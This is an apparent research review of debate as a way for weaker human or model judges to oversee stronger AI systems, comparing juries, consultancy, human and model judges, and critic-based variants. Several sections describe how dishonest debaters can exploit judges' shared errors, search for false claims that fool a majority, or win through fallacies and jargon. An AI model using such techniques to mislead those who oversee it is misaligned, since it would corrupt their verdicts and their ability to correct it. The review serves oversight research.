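Adding judges to a panel makes its verdict more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. In a debate, a successful lie can push every judge below 50% on a particular question, even if they are accurate on average.

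If three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than one of them. *SLMJury* (2026) found something close to this when small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Three judges of that accuracy would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent.

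Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, apply this reasoning to debaters who exploit the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may limit the damage. If the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error and adding more jurors does not help. Carro and colleagues found this pattern when they tested panels of identical models that shared a false belief.

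Suppose three judges each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent. A majority would then accept only 2.8% of false claims chosen at random. But a debater trained against the panel will look for claims in that 2.8%, and may find enough of them to win regularly. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want tests that use the worst claims a debater can find, because an average over assigned claims does not measure how judges handle them. A diverse panel makes false claims that fool the majority rarer, and probably harder to find, but does not eliminate them.

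A developer can also give some judges more weight. Irving and colleagues suggest identifying better judges by testing them separately or by comparing their verdicts with those of a majority. Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 95 could outvote two with a confidence of 40. This worked best for their human panels, but it is risky if the judges who are wrong are just as confident.

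D3 tries to make its jurors differ by assigning them personas, such as a retired professor of ethics, a technology entrepreneur and a social worker. Each juror reads the transcript independently and scores both replies. All the jurors are copies of the same model, GPT-4-Turbo in the main experiments. Harrasse and colleagues compared the verdicts with people's preferences on a set of conversational questions.

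| Jury | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding jurors. Five jurors with 72.5% accuracy each and independent errors would have reached about 87%, so the copies without personas got more than half of that gain. Many of their errors must have been random, perhaps because the two replies were often about equally good. Harrasse and colleagues also report 72.5% for a single judge with no debate, so on these figures the debate did not make a single juror more accurate.

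The personas raised agreement by 5.7 points on tasks involving taste or values, such as writing, role-play and ethics, but by only 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions. A jury meant to catch false answers probably needs members with different knowledge or ways of reasoning, which personas do not give to copies of the same model.

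## Do human judges decide better after a debate?

People who read a debate usually decide better than people who hear from a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Whether they decide better than people who get no help depends on how much the judges could have worked out alone. The gains are largest in experiments that hide a text from the judge. The earliest experiments, which let judges look at the text, found no gain from the arguments.

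### When the judge can open the text

The first test, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave each debater only one turn. The debaters were 14 freelance writers, who read stories from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters, and each attached one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the answers, with the whole story on screen. Sometimes they also saw the extracts, or the extracts and the arguments.

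The workers did best with the extracts alone and worst with only the story. The extracts the writers picked out were useful, but their arguments were not. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was at fault, because the two writers worked separately and neither could point out the other's mistakes.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added the missing replies by writing counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw counter-arguments too. These differences were not statistically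 significant. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges declined to answer more often, and their error rate was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%).

These results are narrower than the two titles suggest. In both experiments, judges who already had extracts chosen by both sides did not do measurably better when they also had the debaters' arguments. The judges could also open the story and check for themselves, which a person supervising a more capable system may be unable to do.

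### When only the debaters can read it

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same dataset but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They took an average of 2.7 rounds to decide in debates and 4.0 in consultancies.

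Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence without being asked.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues see the missed evidence as a sign that more skilled debaters would make judges more accurate. But skill would help the dishonest side too, and the researchers admit they cannot tell from the transcripts which lies would have won but never occurred to their debaters.

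The comparison between debate and consultancy is also imperfectly controlled. The project collected debates from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges did better when it was a consultant for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). An opponent can add little if the judge can already tell that the consultant's answer is wrong.

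Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with more persuasive models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. Human judges were then right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Debate raised people's accuracy by 28 percentage points over having no help, while a single adviser who quoted from the story raised it by 18. Adding an opponent accounted for the other ten points, the same difference that Michael and colleagues found between human debaters and human consultants.

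Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations, and ran five weeks of practice rounds before collecting the 953 test judgments. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate, although they could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

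### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the topic, unlike judges of debates about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. The study recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them.

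Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. That small fall was the net result of large shifts in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | the right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| right | the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| wrong | the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
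| wrong | the wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Together, these figures mean that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If judges kept trusting consultants as much, a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would, on average, lead to more accurate verdicts than these debates did. So the case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how often the consultant is wrong, or when the consultant's errors are the main concern.

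Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The 4.7-point difference was not significant.

In the debates, the two groups had started out almost equally accurate, at 64.2% and 62.0%, so a person's general view of the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Rahman and colleagues therefore showed that debate helps people with opposing outlooks about equally, which is a weaker result than showing that it can overturn a false belief.

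Much of the benefit of debate came from judges keeping answers that were already correct. Among judges who were right and at least 70% confident, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Among those who were that confident but wrong, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

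Rahman and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the human participants' demographic details and beliefs and told the debaters about them. Since the judge and the debaters were copies of one model, these results do not show how well a weaker model would judge.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues, in a paper accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and artificial mirror-image molecules. Each judge first said which of two general statements was true, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges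 began with the wrong general belief.

The participants then chose between two more specific claims. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the technology was not viable. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three simultaneous turns each, and chose again. One side pointed to Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

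The judges had to decide between two confident accounts of the facts without a source text or verified quotations, and they were told not to look anything up. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, three of which used single judges.

| What the judge read | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
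|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then the same claims | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then related claims | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 → 57 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident and no more accurate.

The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. Comparing how often people changed their minds is fairer. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people seem to have followed the consultant more or less regardless of whether it was right. If people in the debate group had started at 51.3% and changed their minds at the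 same rates, they would have reached about 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

Two more groups followed the same steps before a discussion stage, so their results are a check on the headline result. After reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split like this would occur less than one time in a thousand. Reading a debate therefore seems to improve accuracy, but by closer to 10 percentage points than 16.

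An accuracy of 58.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Debate corrected many errors among judges who began with the wrong general belief, raising their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% in the main debate experiment, but they remained unreliable and did not get above 48% in any experiment.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to a related question. After the debate about American policy, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4% on these related claims, compared with 50.6% on the original ones before the debate. The researchers take this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the judges answered different questions before and after. The debaters also had instructions to keep their arguments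 consistent with the general true or false statement, which would have made transfer easier. A judge misled by such a debate could just as easily carry the error over to the related question.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested panels by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards. The members never met. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the study. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028).

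Most of that increase came from reading the debate, after which individual judges in the debate and discussion experiments were already right about 61% of the time. Voting weighted by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, and ordinary voting did so in 45. Weighting takes no extra work if judges report their confidence anyway, but a two-group difference found by reanalysing existing answers is not good evidence that it works better than ordinary voting.

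Discussing a debate after reading it was less useful. In one experiment, groups of two to four people who had read a debate talked it over in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

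Panels of models had similar trouble. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When copies could disagree, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. A discussion among seven varied judges improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the varied judges also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Seven judges did not do reliably better than three under any of the methods.

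### Models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges, with mixed results. They ran each model in two ways. In one, the model simply answered before and after the debate. In the other, its instructions assigned it a general belief about the topic, which was false half the time.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned belief, before → after |
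|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes were significant. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with one. Debate reduced the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B without an assigned belief from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the level of guessing.

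The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* refers to whether judges improved, not to which judges were more accurate. All five models in the table were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate. The models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be confused by it.

Assigning beliefs removed that head start but gave the model conflicting instructions. It was told to answer from its assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, raising its accuracy in those cases from 3.5% to 20.2%. These differences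 may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions as much as how well it judges arguments.

### Rhetoric that changes the verdict

Even if debate corrects more errors than it causes, a debater may be able to win on style. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 369 readers of their detective-story debates. The researchers wrote a plain debate for each of the four stories and then altered one side's arguments in one of four ways:

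- Anchoring built the case around facts from the opening, to keep the judge's first impression in place.
- Verbosity added words and supporting detail that the argument did not need.
- Jargon made ordinary reasoning sound technical or legal.
- Fallacies, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations, replaced some of the sound reasoning.

The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. People chose the altered side 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, so the study does not show which of them works.

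The researchers selected the altered debates for persuasiveness. They showed each one to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of average jargon or padding. They may be a better guide to what debaters could learn in training, where a model judge also rewards whatever persuades it. Arguments selected for persuading models also persuaded people, which suggests that human judges may not catch what model judges miss.

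The experiment was unfair to debate in one respect. The researchers rewrote only one side's turns and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could never point out that a technical term added nothing or that a dilemma was false. Debate is supposed to work through such replies, so the study measures how rhetoric affects a judge when nobody challenges it.

Speaking order complicates the estimate. The first speaker won 71% of the verdicts on plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used the rhetoric, and 50% when the second speaker used it. The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between the last two figures. Compared with the plain debates, however, the rhetoric helped the second speaker a great deal but did not help the first. Few people read the plain versions, so this difference may be due to chance.

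Only 30% of people who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. People who said they were familiar with the technique were just as likely as others to follow it.

Paying attention to the evidence may protect judges better than being suspicious of style. In *The Diamond Necklace*, 85% of the people who based their explanation on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, named the culprit. Only 25% of the others did, and several of them blamed a colonel whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. Across all four stories, the figures were 77% and 46%, but people cited physical evidence mostly in the two easier stories, which explains part of the difference.

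### Correcting errors and rewarding style

The findings of the two studies from October 2026 are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Carro and colleagues measured how often judges were right before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues measured which side won when one of them used extra rhetoric. A debate can make judges more accurate on average even if style can still sway many of their verdicts.

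In Liu and colleagues' study, people were right in about 51% of the plain debates and 52% of the altered ones. Rhetoric changed who won but not how often the winner was right, because the researchers gave it to the right and wrong sides equally often. If only dishonest debaters used it, judges would be right less often. Debate raised judges' accuracy by about ten points in Carro and colleagues' study, and a shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong answer would cancel most of that gain if the two effects added up, which nobody has tested.

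When a single model plays both sides in training, both can learn the same tricks, and style should then mostly make verdicts noisier. A technique that helps a false case more than a true one is more dangerous. Fallacies are an obvious candidate, since an honest debater needs them less. Liu and colleagues report only the average shift over both sides, so their results don't show whether any of their four techniques helps false cases more.

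People could barely tell who was right in the plain detective debates, and judges with little evidence may rely on style instead. The debates of Khan and colleagues gave judges much more evidence because they included verified quotations. Liu and colleagues had no direct judging or consultancy for comparison, so their results cannot show whether reading these debates was better than reading nothing, or whether a single adviser using the same rhetoric would have swayed people even more.

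### Tasks, judges and debaters still untested

All of these experiments asked people to choose between two short answers, one of which the researchers knew to be right. None had people judge a debate about a long proof, a large program or the safety of an AI system, where the reasoning is hard to follow even for a judge who has all the facts. The experiments also didn't cover political or ethical disputes, in which judges may disagree about what counts as a right answer.

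The judges were online workers, students, researchers and trained annotators. None were specialists working slightly beyond their expertise, who are likely to do much of the real supervision. Carro and colleagues also barred judges from looking up disputed facts, to isolate the effect of the debate. A real supervisor could look them up, so these results may underestimate how well a judge with a search engine would do.

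The largest gap is that no experiment has yet tested human judges with a debater trained on human verdicts. The models in these studies followed instructions to argue for a side. Khan and colleagues came closest to such training by selecting the drafts that a model found most persuasive. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the same group of people could learn which mistakes those people make.

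## Do weaker models judge stronger models better after a debate?

A model that cannot read a text decides questions about it much better after seeing a debate than when it has to guess. The gains are smaller and less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Recent experiments suggest that these gains depend on whether the opposing debater recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and on whether the judge checks the objections it reads.

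### Using a model in place of a person

Model judges are cheap and fast. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to models for their 2024 study, far more than any panel of people could handle. Researchers can also change the rules and ask a model the same question again because it doesn't remember earlier debates, whereas Khan and colleagues could show each story to a person only once. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters.

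These results matter because developers already use models to score other models' answers during training, but they are a less reliable guide to how well people would judge. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than model judges under every condition, by 12 percentage points after a debate and 24 after a consultancy. People were also somewhat underconfident, while the models were overconfident.

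People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one debater will beat another. Based on model judges' verdicts, their version of Claude 2.1 rated 139 points above their version of GPT-3.5, so it should win about 69% of debates between the two. But human judges were about equally accurate with either debater. They were clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo, which rated only 62 points above Claude. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates that helped people made some model judges less accurate.

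A judge may also do poorly because it has had little training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train and select models mainly for answering questions directly, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from debates between people. It became about as good a judge as Claude 2.1 when trained only to name the right answer, but got worse when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

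### Debates about a hidden story

In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo played both the debaters and the judge. The judge was weaker only in that it could not read the story. The judge answered correctly 48% of the time with just the question and the two answers, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. The same model was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy without the story and its accuracy with it.

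The researchers then made 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness out of four models, mostly by changing how many drafts of each argument there were to select from. The debaters met in a tournament, and the judge was more accurate when higher-rated debaters argued both sides. In consultancies, where no opponent answers the adviser, more persuasive advisers misled the judge more often.

Much of this success came from finding evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, the judge became more accurate, because the arguments had mostly helped the side defending the wrong answer. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues had found that people benefited from extracts of the story but not from the arguments about them.

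### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues tried debates with nothing hidden from the judge before they settled on the stories. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, debate beat the model's unaided answers on only one of ten question sets, which covered common misconceptions. Claude 2 did not improve when it judged debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters often lacked the knowledge to build a good case.

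Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, using nine sets of questions and debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. Three sets had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge could see everything, and the questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last set used images. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy in direct judging.

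| Judge | Hidden text | Text-only questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the best tests of a weaker judge, and Kenton and colleagues conclude from their results that debate brings a small benefit or none. On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference. Even on questions with a hidden text, all four judges did better when they read the text themselves than when they read a debate about it.

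More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy here too, but only modestly, and mainly on the questions with a hidden text. Debate may have looked more effective in this study than it would with deceptive models, because developers had trained these models to be honest, which could have made them worse at defending a wrong answer.

### Who chooses the sides

In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, but half the consultants were assigned to argue for the wrong answer. A developer using a model as an adviser would normally let it recommend its own best answer, so the comparison makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes this qualification in its summary of the experiments of 2023 and 2024, reporting that judges do worse after a consultancy than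 after a debate "when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time".

Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side, with open debate, where one debater picks a side and the opponent must argue the other. For this, they used only existing sessions, selecting those in which a model's assigned answer matched the answer it gave when asked the question directly.

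Judges were on average at least as accurate after open consultancy as after open debate. But they accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. After an open debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the stronger model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, as it did on the text-only questions with nothing hidden.

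| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 80% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 90% | 40% |
| Judge is right overall | 77% | 77% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 16% | 9% |

The two judges are equally accurate. After open consultancy, 16% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same share as if nobody had judged them. Debate nearly halves that share but also rejects more right answers. In this example, debate is clearly better if the accepted answers earn a reward in training, but the two methods are equally good for a user who just wants an answer.

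In open debate, the opponent must still attack an answer that may be right. In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, the critic can instead agree with the proposer's solution, and the judge decides whether to accept that solution. They mainly compare these debates with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic, so any difference must come from the critic.

When both models can choose their positions, both can argue for wrong answers, which can't happen if they are assigned two different answers and one is right. In a study of coding and reasoning tasks published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let the participants take whatever positions they liked, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible, and reading a debate made them more likely to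 do so. Judges who saw the proposed answers without any arguments did as well as or better than judges who read a debate or a consultancy.

### Five pairs of models

A May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues had better results. It used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. A program could check every solution, and nothing was hidden from the judge.

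The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can have a high accuracy if most of the solutions are right. F1 measures how well the judge identifies one class of solution, either the right ones or the wrong ones. It combines precision (the share of the solutions the judge puts in that class that belong there) with recall (the share of the solutions in that class that the judge finds):

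F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right solutions and the F1 for wrong ones.

Macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy. Suppose a proposer produces 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

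| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points |
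| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The gain for the first pair depended partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified them. They consider this figure more reliable, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

In the three pairs that improved, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed. F1 for wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, and F1 for right solutions by only 4 to 7. A proposer's explanation tends to make a judge more willing to accept a solution, right or wrong, but the critic gives the judge a specific reason for doubt, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Unlike the other judges, Opus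 4.5 had been too reluctant to accept right solutions, so its verdicts most often changed from rejecting a right solution to accepting it.

Debate also uses more computation than consultancy because a second model has to write. When the researchers gave the judge a second independent consultant on the programming problems, the judge still did worse than with debate.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

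In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at checking solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic for Qwen3-4B was better by only 0.7 points of macro-F1. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not help judges that could check about equally well.

The researchers reviewed some of the judges' written explanations to see whether the judges had tested the objections. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself instead of just summarising what it had read.

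| Judge | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

When the transcript included a critic, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and reported that the two sides disagreed. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that telling judges to reason before deciding tended to lower their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then disregarded the debaters' better reasoning. The two findings are compatible if the 2024 judges were too weak for their own checking to help much.

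In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion without the judge. The judge's checking becomes valuable when the critic might be lying. These experiments did not test that case, because nobody had told or trained the critics to mislead the judge. When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution and seldom invented a flaw in a good one.

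Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also derived the two conditions from the same results the conditions are meant to explain. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data cannot show whether one would be enough. A simpler explanation, that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, fits about as well. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), their account of the work, updated in June, describes the split this way. Among the three judges of code, only the best programmer benefited. The judges of the puzzles solved few of them alone, but the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, and both judges were capable models from leading companies.

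A developer can check for both conditions before relying on debate by testing a critic and a judge on tasks with known answers. It is unclear whether the results would predict anything about tasks without known answers, such as assessing a research plan. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from debate over a single judge in checking research code.

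### How far the gap can grow

Overseeing a very capable system through debate would require a judge to evaluate much stronger debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how results change as models improve. They ran three-round debates with 13 models, using 20 questions from each of four datasets, and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. They compared both ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

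On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge as debaters. This is likely because more capable models argue both the right and the wrong side better. On the fourth dataset, yes-or-no questions about short articles, neither skill changed much with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. But the results also mean that the judge did not become more accurate when the debaters were stronger, whereas it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

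The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model was 400 Elo points above the first judge, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimate allows for intermediate models, each overseeing a stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape.

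Debate leads the other games here mostly because of how the games work. As Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. So 51.7% is barely better than guessing in a single debate. That estimate is also an extrapolation to a gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena, well beyond the 274 points spanned by the models in the debates.

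### Letting the experts settle it

If weak judges are bad at deciding between two clever arguments, another option is to ask less of them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decided. The method works as follows:

1. Two expert models answer a question independently. The researchers kept only questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right.
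2. Each expert reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
3. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

In the debates used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout. Jiang and colleagues also showed judges two independent consultancies, one from each expert. The 620 multiple-choice questions came from three very difficult sets. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

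| Correct answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge after two independent consultancies | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| The better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs of experts, judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate, which is about what they would score by choosing between the experts' two answers at random. Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, stronger judges did about three points better after a debate.

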